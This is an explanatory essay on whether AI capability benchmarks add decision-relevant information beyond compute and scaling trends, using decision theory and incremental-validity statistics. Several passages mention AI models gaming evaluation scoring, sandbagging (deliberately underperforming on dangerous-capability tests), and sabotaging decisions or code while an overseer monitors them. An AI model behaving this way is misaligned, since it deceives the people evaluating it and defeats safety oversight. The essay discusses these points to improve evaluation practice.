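# Do AI capability benchmarks tell decision-makers more than training compute and scaling trends already do?

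## The question: compute, trends and benchmarks as rival predictors

A capability evaluation is any test of what an AI model can do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Specialists also probe models by hand, and researchers run trials in which people attempt tasks with a model's help. Developers and governments use the results when deciding whether to release, restrict or regulate a model.

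Before anyone runs a new test, the developer already knows how much computation went into the model, how large it is, when it is due out, and how it or its predecessors did on older tests. These baseline predictors narrow the range of likely scores on the new test, sometimes by a lot. This raises the question of what the new test adds, and whether it ever adds enough to change a decision.

Suppose a developer has just finished training a language model. Its engineers know that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They also have benchmark scores and compute figures for their last ten models, so they can fit a trend line and forecast the new model's score. Someone on the team proposes one more evaluation before release, on long software tasks that the model has to carry out by itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR,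 describes the work such an evaluation involves. METR's staff connect the model to suitable tools, launch six runs on each task, about 1,000 in all, and then check by hand the runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks in practice.

If the trend from earlier models already predicts the score to within a point or two, the developer learns very little from those weeks of testing. If it doesn't, the developer still has to ask whether any possible score would make it hold the model back.

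### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model two numbers give a good estimate: N, the count of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D, the count of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The approximation is

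C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the factor of six. When the model processes one token, each of its N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Training then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about 6N per token.

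*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The shortcut for estimating training compute multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla was meant to match the compute budget of an earlier model, Gopher, which the paper puts at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the shortcut gives 5.04 × 10²³, an eighth below the paper's figure. The shortcut omits some computation, such as the part that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters in use.

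One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, with a margin of error of 30%. They give the example of a language model with one billion parameters, whose developer used 370,000 chip-hours. At half of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is slightly more than Chinchilla used, although the model is one-seventieth the size. Model size and compute are therefore separate predictors, although people often use one as a stand-in for the other.

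A model's training compute total depends partly on convention. The Commission counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic training data. It lets developers leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Two models with the same official figure may therefore have benefited from very different amounts of uncounted compute.

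### Scaling laws, scaling trends and the time horizon

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from its compute, parameter count or data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. In the basic form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, loss falls towards a floor as a power of scale:

loss = floor + constant × scale^(−α)

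The exponent α tends to be small for language models. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor term, doubling the parameter count lowers the loss by about 5%, provided that data and training time do not limit performance.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave model size and data a term each:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the last is the penalty for stopping after a finite amount of training. The formula can give different losses for the same compute, depending on how the developer divides the budget between N and D, and its purpose was to find the best division. The resulting rule of thumb, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives a budget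 of 120N². A developer with 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to spend can solve for N and get 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla. If it knows the formula's constants, it can also estimate the final loss before training starts.

Scaling laws have limits as predictors. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental settings can have different slopes. Nobody releases or withholds a model because of its loss, either. Predicting a benchmark score from loss takes another fitted step, and predicting real-world harm or usefulness from that score takes one more, with its own errors.

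A scaling trend is the path of capability over time or compute, fitted to earlier models and extended forward. It is looser than a scaling law, which researchers can derive by training a family of models on one recipe and varying only the scale. A trend is usually fitted to whatever models companies have released, each with its own data and methods.

One common measure for plotting capability trends is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To find it, METR fits a curve of success rate against human working time and takes the point where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

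*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth may have sped up since 2024. This is a scaling trend over calendar time and does not include compute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Ability therefore need not grow steadily when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate.

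### How a capability index works

Single benchmarks make poor axes for a long trend because they saturate: the best models all end up close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A capability index gets round this by estimating one score per model from its results on many benchmarks. The public one that comes up most in what follows is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Every model gets a capability, every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and

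predicted score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a worked example with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of abstract visual puzzles.

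| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The bottom left figure is 0.59, the logistic of 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.368. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, the steeper test, is better at distinguishing models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but worse at distinguishing models outside that range.

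The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a model's capability from its benchmark score. If one model was tested only on WeirdML and scored 59%, and another was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%, both would have an estimated capability of about 150. They would be level on the index even though they have no test in common and their raw scores differ by 13 points.

That works only if the difficulties and slopes are right, and those come from other models that have scores on both benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plainer companion to the paper, likens this to chess, where both players and puzzles have Elo ratings. In practice a computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. When a model has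 very few scores, its capability is hard to estimate, and Epoch AI now leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

The size of the numbers is arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gaps between models are meaningful, but Epoch AI warns that a model's value can shift as new results are added to the fit, even if its own scores have not changed.

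The ECI is calculated from benchmark scores alone, without compute or release date, so we can fairly test how closely it follows either. It assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but defend as the simplest thing to try. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good at its speciality, and a developer can raise its models' ECI by tuning them to popular benchmarks. The difference between a model's actual score and the score the formula predicts is called a residual. It may be noise, or it may reflect the particular skill that a regulator cares about.

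### Three baselines that are easy to mix up

Whether benchmarks provide new information depends on what decision-makers are assumed to know already, and there are at least three possible assumptions.

One predictor is training compute or model size, which describes what went into the model and requires no test of the model itself. But to turn a figure such as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a forecast score, someone must first have tested earlier models and fitted a line to their results. If a developer has ten past results, its compute baseline already rests on ten rounds of evaluation, and the only open question is whether it needs an eleventh.

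Another predictor is the trend over time. It needs only a model's release date, so outsiders can use it even when the developer keeps the compute figure private. But it combines the effects of more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues separate these by writing a model's capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises from year to year, a line fitted to last year's models on compute alone will underestimate this year's. A trend over time includes the rise in b, but it gives a company's largest and cheapest models the same forecast if they come out on the same day.

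Another predictor is existing benchmark scores, taken individually or combined into an index. Because these scores are themselves evaluation results, the claim that a particular benchmark adds nothing beyond other benchmarks is different from the claim that benchmarks add nothing beyond compute. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

If two developers use the same compute but one has much better training data, a compute baseline gives both models the same forecast. An old benchmark might score the model with better data at 70% and the other at 50%, and a new benchmark might then give exactly the results the old one predicted. The new test would be a waste of money, but testing would still be useful because compute alone could not have shown the gap. In another case, every old benchmark has saturated, with all models scoring between 97% and 99%, and a harder new one spreads them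 out in exact order of compute. This new test adds a great deal to the old scores but nothing to the compute figures. Evidence that benchmarks largely repeat one another is therefore a reason to run fewer of them, but it would take a separate argument to show that a developer could stop testing and rely on compute figures.

### Three moments of decision

The baselines also become available at different times.

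Before training, the developer decides whether to spend the money and how large a model to build, and a government may want notice that a very large model is coming. There is no model to test yet, but its training compute can already be estimated because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, a developer often knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long. The European Commission wants providers to make this estimate before the main training run begins, because EU law attaches duties to a compute threshold. Everything else at this point is a forecast from earlier models. Once training is under way, the developer can test partly trained versions, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve gives a rough prediction of the later loss, but the finished model can't be evaluated until training ends.

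After training and before release, the developer has the actual compute figure, the final loss and as many test results as it is willing to pay for. The team in the opening example is at this stage. It can release the model, release it to a few customers, add safeguards, or shelve it. Each extra week of testing delays whichever option it chooses. But rushed tests can mislead, because scores depend on elicitation, the effort put into prompting, tools and scaffolding (the software around the model) to bring out what it can do. A poor result after two days' work might reflect too little elicitation rather than a lack of capability.

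After a model's release, outsiders can run their own tests and watch what people do with it, and independent results often come at this stage. METR warns that its measurements may come some time after a release or never, and in May 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no measurements. Decision-makers have fewer options after release. A company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose parameters it has published for download. A late result may still inform decisions about the next model, as one more existing benchmark score.

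## Decision theory: when a test result is worth having

A developer deciding whether to pay for one more evaluation has much the same problem as a shop deciding whether to survey its customers before it orders stock. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the standard way to solve it. The decision-maker lists the available actions and the states the world might be in, gives each state a probability, and puts a loss on every pairing of an action with a state. She can act at once or run an experiment first. To judge the experiment before running it, she takes each result it could give, finds the best action after that result, and averages the expected losses, weighting each result by its probability. The value of information is the saving:

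value = lowest expected loss now − average lowest expected loss after seeing the result

Loss here means opportunity loss, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best action for the true state.

A test's value comes entirely from the choices it changes, so it is worth nothing if the decision-maker would do the same thing after every possible result. Ronald Howard made this point in *Information Value Theory* (1966), a paper about how much a company should pay to resolve its uncertainties before bidding for a contract. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone. Howard objected that no such measure can be used to show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because it leaves out the consequences.

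Howard measured the value of a result by the most one should pay for it, while Raiffa and Schlaifer used the gain in expected utility. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the utility measure to compare information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter. In the example below, the decision-maker minimises expected loss, so the two measures agree.

### A release decision worked through

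Suppose a model is either dangerous or safe, and the developer can release it or withhold it. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, withholding a safe one causes a loss of 10, and the right choice causes no loss. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 100p for releasing it and 10(1 − p) for withholding it. The two are equal at p = 1/11, or about 9%, so the developer should withhold the model if p is above that threshold and release it if p is below.

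The developer can also run a test that flags 90% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.9) and clears 80% of safe ones (a specificity of 0.8).

Compute and trend lines suggest a 20% chance that this model is dangerous. The loss is 100 for releasing a dangerous model and 10 for withholding a safe one. Without the test, the developer would withhold the model, at an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Out of 100 such models, the test would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 16 of the 80 safe ones. The developer would withhold the 34 flagged models, since more than half are dangerous, and release the 66 cleared ones, since only 2 of them (about 3%) are dangerous. The total loss would be 2 × 100 + 16 × 10 = 360, or 3.6 per model, compared with 8 without the test.

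If the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 1%, the developer would release it without a test. A flag raises that probability to 4.3%, which is still below the 9% threshold for withholding, so the developer releases it anyway. If the prior is 60%, the developer would withhold the model without a test, and a clear result lowers the probability only to 16%, so it still withholds. The test is worth nothing in either case because no result would change the decision.

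The test has value only if the probability of danger before testing is between about 2% and 44%. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a clear result multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. The threshold probability of 1/11 is equivalent to odds of 1 to 10. A flag can raise the odds above that threshold only if they start above 1/45, a probability of about 2%. A clear result can bring them below it only if they start below 8/10, a probability of about 44%.

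| Prior probability of danger | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without it | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clear result | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | release | 1.0 | 4.3% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | release | 5.0 | 19% | 0.7% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 9.1% | either | 9.1 | 31% | 1.2% | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 20% | withhold | 8.0 | 53% | 3.0% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
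| 40% | withhold | 6.0 | 75% | 7.7% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 60% | withhold | 4.0 | 87% | 16% | 4.0 | 0 |

### New results that change nothing

A flag more than quadruples the probability of danger when the prior is 1%, and a clear result cuts it by almost three-quarters when the prior is 60%. Both results would count as new information on statistical measures of added prediction, but neither is useful to this developer. Always obeying the test would raise the expected loss from 1 to 2.1 at the 1% prior and from 4 to 6.8 at the 60% prior.

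Near the threshold, by contrast, even a much weaker test can be worth having. If the prior is 9% and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, a flag raises the probability to 13% and a clear result lowers it to 6%. A developer might get shifts this small from a score slightly off its forecast. But these probabilities fall on either side of the threshold, so the test cuts the expected loss from 9 to 7.2. A developer therefore can't judge much about whether a residual matters from its size without also knowing how close the baseline predictors had already put the model to the threshold.

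A test's value depends on the losses as much as on the probabilities. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold drops to about 1%, and the original test has value only for priors between roughly 0.2% and 7%. At a prior of 20%, its value falls from 4.4 to zero, because the developer would withhold the model whatever the result. At a prior of 1%, its value rises from zero to 6.9. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether an evaluation is worth running if they disagree about how bad the harm would be.

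This is a good reason to identify the decision before building the test, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends. Its checklist starts with who will use the results, which decision depends on them, and whether experts will interpret the output or an automatic rule will turn it into a verdict. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) criticises evaluators for concentrating on what models can do, which leaves organisations adopting AI without evidence of what happens once people use it. Without that evidence, a decision-maker has trouble assigning values such as 100 and 10 to the outcomes.

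An organisation may also be unable to act on what it learns. The working paper *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) models a company that evaluates an AI agent it has already deployed. If the company has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, it gains nothing from the evaluation programme and loses what it spends on it. If it can repair only one of two faults, learning which is worse is worth the difference between them. If repairs are free and unlimited, the company fixes everything anyway, so it again gains nothing from the evaluation.

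The company that Zhang and Esposito studied shows how the problem can arise, although they did not estimate these two results from data. The company runs an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, its reviewers scored 14 batches of recordings, roughly one a fortnight, while engineers made only three deployments that changed the agent's behaviour in production. The first was on 12 April and the next on 16 July, so after reviewers found a fault in early May, more than two months passed before a logged deployment could fix it.

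### Free information and Blackwell's ordering

In the table, the test never has a negative value. The same is true for any single decision-maker who has well-defined probabilities, understands the test and pays nothing for it. She can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so her best plan with the result is at least as good as her best plan without it.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when one test is at least as good as another for everybody, whatever their priors and losses. Test A is at least as informative as test B if someone could reproduce B's results by adding random noise to A's results. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when every decision-maker who minimises expected loss would do at least as well with A as with B, in every decision.

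Many pairs of tests fail the condition in both directions. Compare the original test with one that flags only half of dangerous models but never flags a safe one. At a prior of 1%, the original is worthless, while the second test is worth 0.5 because a flag proves the model is dangerous and the developer would withhold it. At a prior of 20%, the original is worth 4.4 and the second test is worth nothing, because even a clear result leaves an 11% chance of danger and the developer withholds the model either way. Neither test is more informative for every decision, so anyone ranking evaluations would have to specify which decision the ranking is for.

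When a new test is added to old ones, Blackwell's comparison should be between the old results alone and the old results plus the new one. The larger set can't be less informative. But if the new score is just an old score with independent noise added, the larger set is no more informative either, so the new test has no value for any decision.

### How a test can leave people worse off

Raiffa and Schlaifer give an upper limit on what to spend on an evaluation. No experiment is worth more than the expected loss from the best choice made without it, because even perfect knowledge can only remove that loss. In the release example, the limit is 8 at a prior of 20% and 1 at a prior of 1%. An imperfect test is worth less. If the original test costs 2, it is worth running only at priors between about 4% and 33%.

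Delay adds to the cost and can make a result out of date. Zhang and Esposito treat an agent's reliability as drifting between evaluations, as suppliers update the underlying model and the mix of users changes. In their simplified model, the best interval between evaluations is about √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ is the loss from being wrong, and q is the variance that drift adds each week. Quadrupling q halves the interval. They estimate that an evaluation of the interviewing agent stops being useful after about five weeks, when the uncertainty in the forecast is as large as the biggest change they saw from any deployment. They call this estimate imprecise, and it rests on a handful of sudden shifts.

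Misreading the result is more dangerous, because even free information can then do harm. Suppose the developer believes the test's sensitivity is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. At a prior of 20%, it releases every model the test clears, including half of the dangerous ones. Its expected loss is 11.6, compared with 8 without the test. Following the test result is worse than ignoring it whenever the true sensitivity is below 0.68. A developer who knew the true sensitivity would do no worse than without the test, since it would see that a cleared model still has a 14% chance of being dangerous and withhold it.

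Such mistakes are easy to make because nobody observes capability directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is, and show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. Human scorers also introduce error. Two of the reviewers of the interviewing agent differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches. The raw scores levelled off when the stricter one joined, but Zhang and Esposito found that the agent was improving after they adjusted for who did the scoring.

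The theorem covers one decision-maker, but evaluations often involve several parties with different interests. Suppose a regulator has the losses above and a prior of 20%, and a developer who wants to release its model is allowed to design the test. The developer picks a test that clears every safe model and 40% of dangerous ones. A cleared model then has a probability of danger of exactly 1/11, at which the regulator is willing to allow release. The chance of release rises from zero to 88%, while the regulator's expected loss stays at 8. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The example assumes that the regulator understands the test perfectly, and a regulator who took the result at face value could do much worse.

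A misaligned model could also recognise a hacking evaluation and deliberately do badly on it, a possibility raised in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Researchers call this sandbagging, and it would make the test least sensitive for the models it is meant to catch.

The assumption of well-defined probabilities also matters. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that information can have negative value for people who face ambiguity, meaning that no single set of probabilities describes their beliefs. Whether it does depends on their attitude to ambiguity. A regulator who can't choose between a prior of 1% and one of 20% faces roughly this kind of ambiguity.

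### Ruling a capability out

A developer can rule a capability out only if it can trust a clear result. A clear result multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, so its value depends mostly on how rarely the test misses a dangerous model. In the release example with a prior of 60%, the test would need a sensitivity of about 95% before a clear result could justify release. Sensitivity is hard to estimate because the developer has to know how many capable models the test would miss.

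Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability within the current approach. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with better prompting, extra training or new tools, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have already found the most it can do. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. With scaffolding from a later project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

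They also doubt that evaluators can rely on early warnings. Developers often assume in their safety frameworks that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear some time before dangerous ones, leaving time to add safeguards. But the gap may be shorter than the interval between evaluations, or a single advance may produce both abilities at once. For a misaligned system acting on its own, a test after training may come too late to inform the choice it was meant for, because the harm could begin during training or internal use.

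This is a convincing argument that tests can't provide proof, but a release decision doesn't always need proof. In the example, the developer only needs to get the probability of danger below 1/11, and a test with known, moderately high sensitivity can do that. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse, because evaluators would only need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities. Evaluators might manage this with access to versions of the model without safety training, for example, provided nobody steals the model's weights.

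Their case becomes much stronger as the stakes rise. If the harm from a dangerous release were 100,000 instead of 100 and the prior stayed at 20%, a clear result would justify release only if the test missed fewer than about one dangerous model in 3,000. No evaluator could establish so low a miss rate from a model's failure on a few dozen tasks.

In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud describes running into this problem with a team at Anthropic. The team found it hard to argue from a few narrow tasks that a model was safe, and harder still to decide what levels of hacking, planning and social engineering skill, in combination, should count as dangerous. The team moved to more realistic tests in which a model tries to sabotage a person's decision or codebase while an overseer looks for suspicious behaviour. It then used statistics from single interactions to simulate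 a year-long deployment with hundreds of thousands of them, and worked back to a threshold. Scale matters because a failure that happens once in 10,000 interactions would probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but would happen about 20 times in 200,000. Duvenaud does not think the new tests fully solve the problem.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a formal model of how tests miss things. They put danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators can order their tests along it. A test for a level above the model's true level always comes back negative, so there are no false alarms. Below the true level, tests detect danger at a rate r, which can be high in some parts of the scale and low in others. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If r is constant, the probability of failing to notice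 that a model at level y has passed a threshold y* is

probability of a miss = exp(−r × (y − y*))

If r varies, its integral between the two levels replaces the product.

In one illustration, danger is measured on a scale up to 10, the threshold is 5, and new models become more dangerous by one unit per time step. Evaluators using tests with a high detection rate notice the crossing after half a step on average. With weaker tests that have a quarter of that detection rate, they take 1.5 steps on average when they notice it, and they miss it a little under 10% of the time. Sensitivity in this model depends on how far a system is past the threshold, so the weaker tests reach a sensitivity of 0.9 only when a system is almost five units over. If testing is sparse above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing completely rises to about 40% for the weaker tests and 10% for the stronger ones.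 If the threshold itself is in the sparsely tested region, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests do give false alarms, and r is hard to work out from published evaluations. They also leave for later work an estimator of what a model cannot do, which a developer would need to rule out a capability. They advise splitting a fixed testing budget between the current frontier and more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the frontier, their underestimate of danger keeps growing, and if they test only for a distant threshold, they may not see models approaching it.

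### Cheap predictors first, costly tests second

A test has value only for a middle range of priors, so a developer or regulator can use compute and trends to decide which models to test. Suppose a regulator has 100 models. Based on compute and trends, 70 of them have a 1% chance of being dangerous, 20 have a 20% chance and 10 have a 60% chance. The original test costs 3 per model. Testing all 100 costs 300 and saves 88, all of it from the 20 models in the middle group. Testing only those 20 costs 60 and saves the same 88.

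The same reasoning applies to a second test. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a sequential analysis, in which the decision-maker asks after each result whether the next experiment is still worth running. For the model with a prior of 20%, a more thorough test with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95 is worth 1.8 if the first test flagged the model and 2.4 if it cleared the model. The second test is worth more for a cleared model because the developer was about to release it, at a possible cost of 100, whereas withholding a flagged model costs at most 10. If the thorough test costs 2, the developer should run it only on models that the first test cleared.

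Those figures assume that the two tests make independent mistakes. If both miss a capability for the same reason, such as poor elicitation, the second adds much less. A cheap test and an expensive one that share tools and prompts may give little more protection than the cheap test alone.

Skipping tests also works only if the baseline predictors are right about which models are safe. Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely too heavily on past trends may be slow to notice when danger starts to rise faster. A model with a true risk of 20% that the trend line puts at 1% would go untested, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. A developer can guard against this by testing a few of the models it expects to be safe. If the tests flag more of them than expected, the developer has reason to distrust the trend and raise its prior risk estimates for the next models.

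## Statistics: how to measure what a new evaluation adds

The developer in the release example knew how often its test would flag a dangerous model and how often it would clear a safe one. Real evaluations rarely come with those figures, so analysts have to use past models to estimate how much a new score improves on a forecast made from compute, release date and older benchmarks.

Psychologists worked on this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. Lee Sechrest proposed the idea of incremental validity in 1963. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) describes his argument that a test meant for practical use must improve on predictions from information people collect anyway. For a clinical test, that information was a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview. He also wanted the test to improve on simpler, cheaper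 tests. A test could do much better than chance and still fail this requirement.

The incremental validity of an AI evaluation is how much its score improves predictions of a target outcome when added to the baseline predictors, meaning the information people already have. The target outcome is whatever the decision depends on, such as real-world harm or usefulness.

### Nested regression

The usual method fits two equations to the same set of models:

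outcome = a + b × baseline

outcome = a + b × baseline + c × new score

The second fit re-estimates a and b. Each fit has an R², the share of variation in the outcome that the equation accounts for. The new score adds the difference between the two R² values. Statisticians call the equations nested because the shorter one is the longer one with c set to zero.

Hunsley and Meyer cite an example from hiring. Tests of general mental ability correlate 0.51 with job performance, and adding a sample of the applicant's work raises the combined correlation to 0.63. R², the square of the correlation, therefore rises from 0.26 to 0.40.

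The method credits the baseline with any predictive power the two predictors share, so it is a strict test of the new one. Hunsley and Meyer advise researchers to choose the order in which predictors enter the model themselves, because software that picks the best-fitting predictor at each step tends to fit chance patterns in the sample.

With one baseline predictor, three correlations are enough to work out the gain:

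gain in R² = (r_new − r_base × r_both)² / (1 − r_both²)

Here r_new is the new score's correlation with the outcome, r_base is the baseline's correlation with the outcome, and r_both is the correlation between the new score and the baseline. If the new score added nothing to the baseline's prediction of the outcome, its correlation with the outcome would be r_base × r_both.

Suppose a capability index correlates 0.80 with the outcome, for an R² of 0.64. Benchmark A correlates 0.75 with the outcome and 0.90 with the index. If A were related to the outcome only through the index, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The remaining 0.03 adds only 0.03²/(1 − 0.90²) = 0.005 to R². Benchmark B correlates 0.50 with the outcome and 0.30 with the index. The same calculation gives an expected correlation of 0.24, and the remaining 0.26 adds 0.26²/(1 − 0.30²) = 0.074 to R², about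 sixteen times as much as A adds.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with the index | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Gain in R² over the index | 0.005 | 0.074 |
| Partial correlation | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Reduction in typical forecast error | 0.7% | 11% |

Anyone choosing a single predictor should prefer A to B, but a developer that already has the index should choose B. Hunsley and Meyer suggest, as a rough guide, that a third predictor makes a reasonable contribution if the square root of its gain is between 0.15 and 0.20. That figure is 0.07 for A and 0.27 for B. They based this range on typical correlations in psychology, so it may not apply to AI models.

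### Other ways to measure the addition

The partial correlation in the table measures how the benchmark relates to the outcome after removing what the baseline index predicts about each. An analyst uses the index to predict the outcome and, separately, the benchmark, then correlates the two sets of errors. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation left unexplained by the index that the benchmark explains, about 1% for A and 21% for B. This share is useful when the index already predicts the outcome very well, because the gain in R² can't exceed what the index left unexplained.

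Correlations can miss curved relationships, such as a benchmark that matters only above a certain score. Mutual information doesn't have this weakness. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, define it as the fall in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Conditional mutual information measures the fall that remains once the baseline is known:

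I(outcome; new score | baseline) = H(outcome | baseline) − H(outcome | baseline, new score)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If all the scores follow bell curves, the formula reduces to −½ log₂(1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation. That gives about 0.01 bits for A and 0.17 for B. Otherwise, an analyst needs results from many models to estimate the formula's value. Bowyer and colleagues used mutual information to select small sets of questions that predict a full benchmark score, and their method worked poorly when they had results from very few models.

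An analyst can also grade the forecasts directly. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the baseline forecast gave a model a 20% chance of passing some danger threshold, the forecast with the new benchmark gave it 5%, and the model passed. The new forecast then scores worse by log(20/5), or 1.4 in natural logarithms. The analyst averages these differences over held-out models, which are models not used to fit either equation. Adding a predictor cannot lower R² on the original models, but it can lower the held-out log score, and tends to if the new benchmark contributes mostly noise. If both forecasts use the correct probabilities, the average gain equals the conditional mutual information.

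### The measurement-error trap

A benchmark can appear to add something even when it measures nothing new. Suppose the outcome we want to predict depends only on a model's true scale, the effective amount of training behind it, and in fact is that scale. Recorded compute measures true scale with a reliability of 0.8, so 80% of the variation in recorded compute reflects true scale and the rest is error. A benchmark measures true scale with the same reliability, but its errors are separate from those in recorded compute.

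Each measure then correlates √0.8 = 0.894 with the outcome, and the two correlate 0.8 with each other. The gain from adding the benchmark is

(0.894 − 0.894 × 0.8)² / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.032/0.36 = 0.089

This is a larger gain than Benchmark B's. The partial correlation is 0.67, and a study of about 16 models would have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. The benchmark improves the regression's predictions because the compute figure is an imperfect control for scale, and two noisy measures of scale are more accurate together than one alone.

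*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The paper simulates 120 days on which the only record of heat is people's own ratings, with a reliability of 0.4. Sales and deaths correlated 0.49, and the correlation was still 0.33 after controlling for the ratings. Controlling for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths "over and above" the heat ratings 92% of the time.

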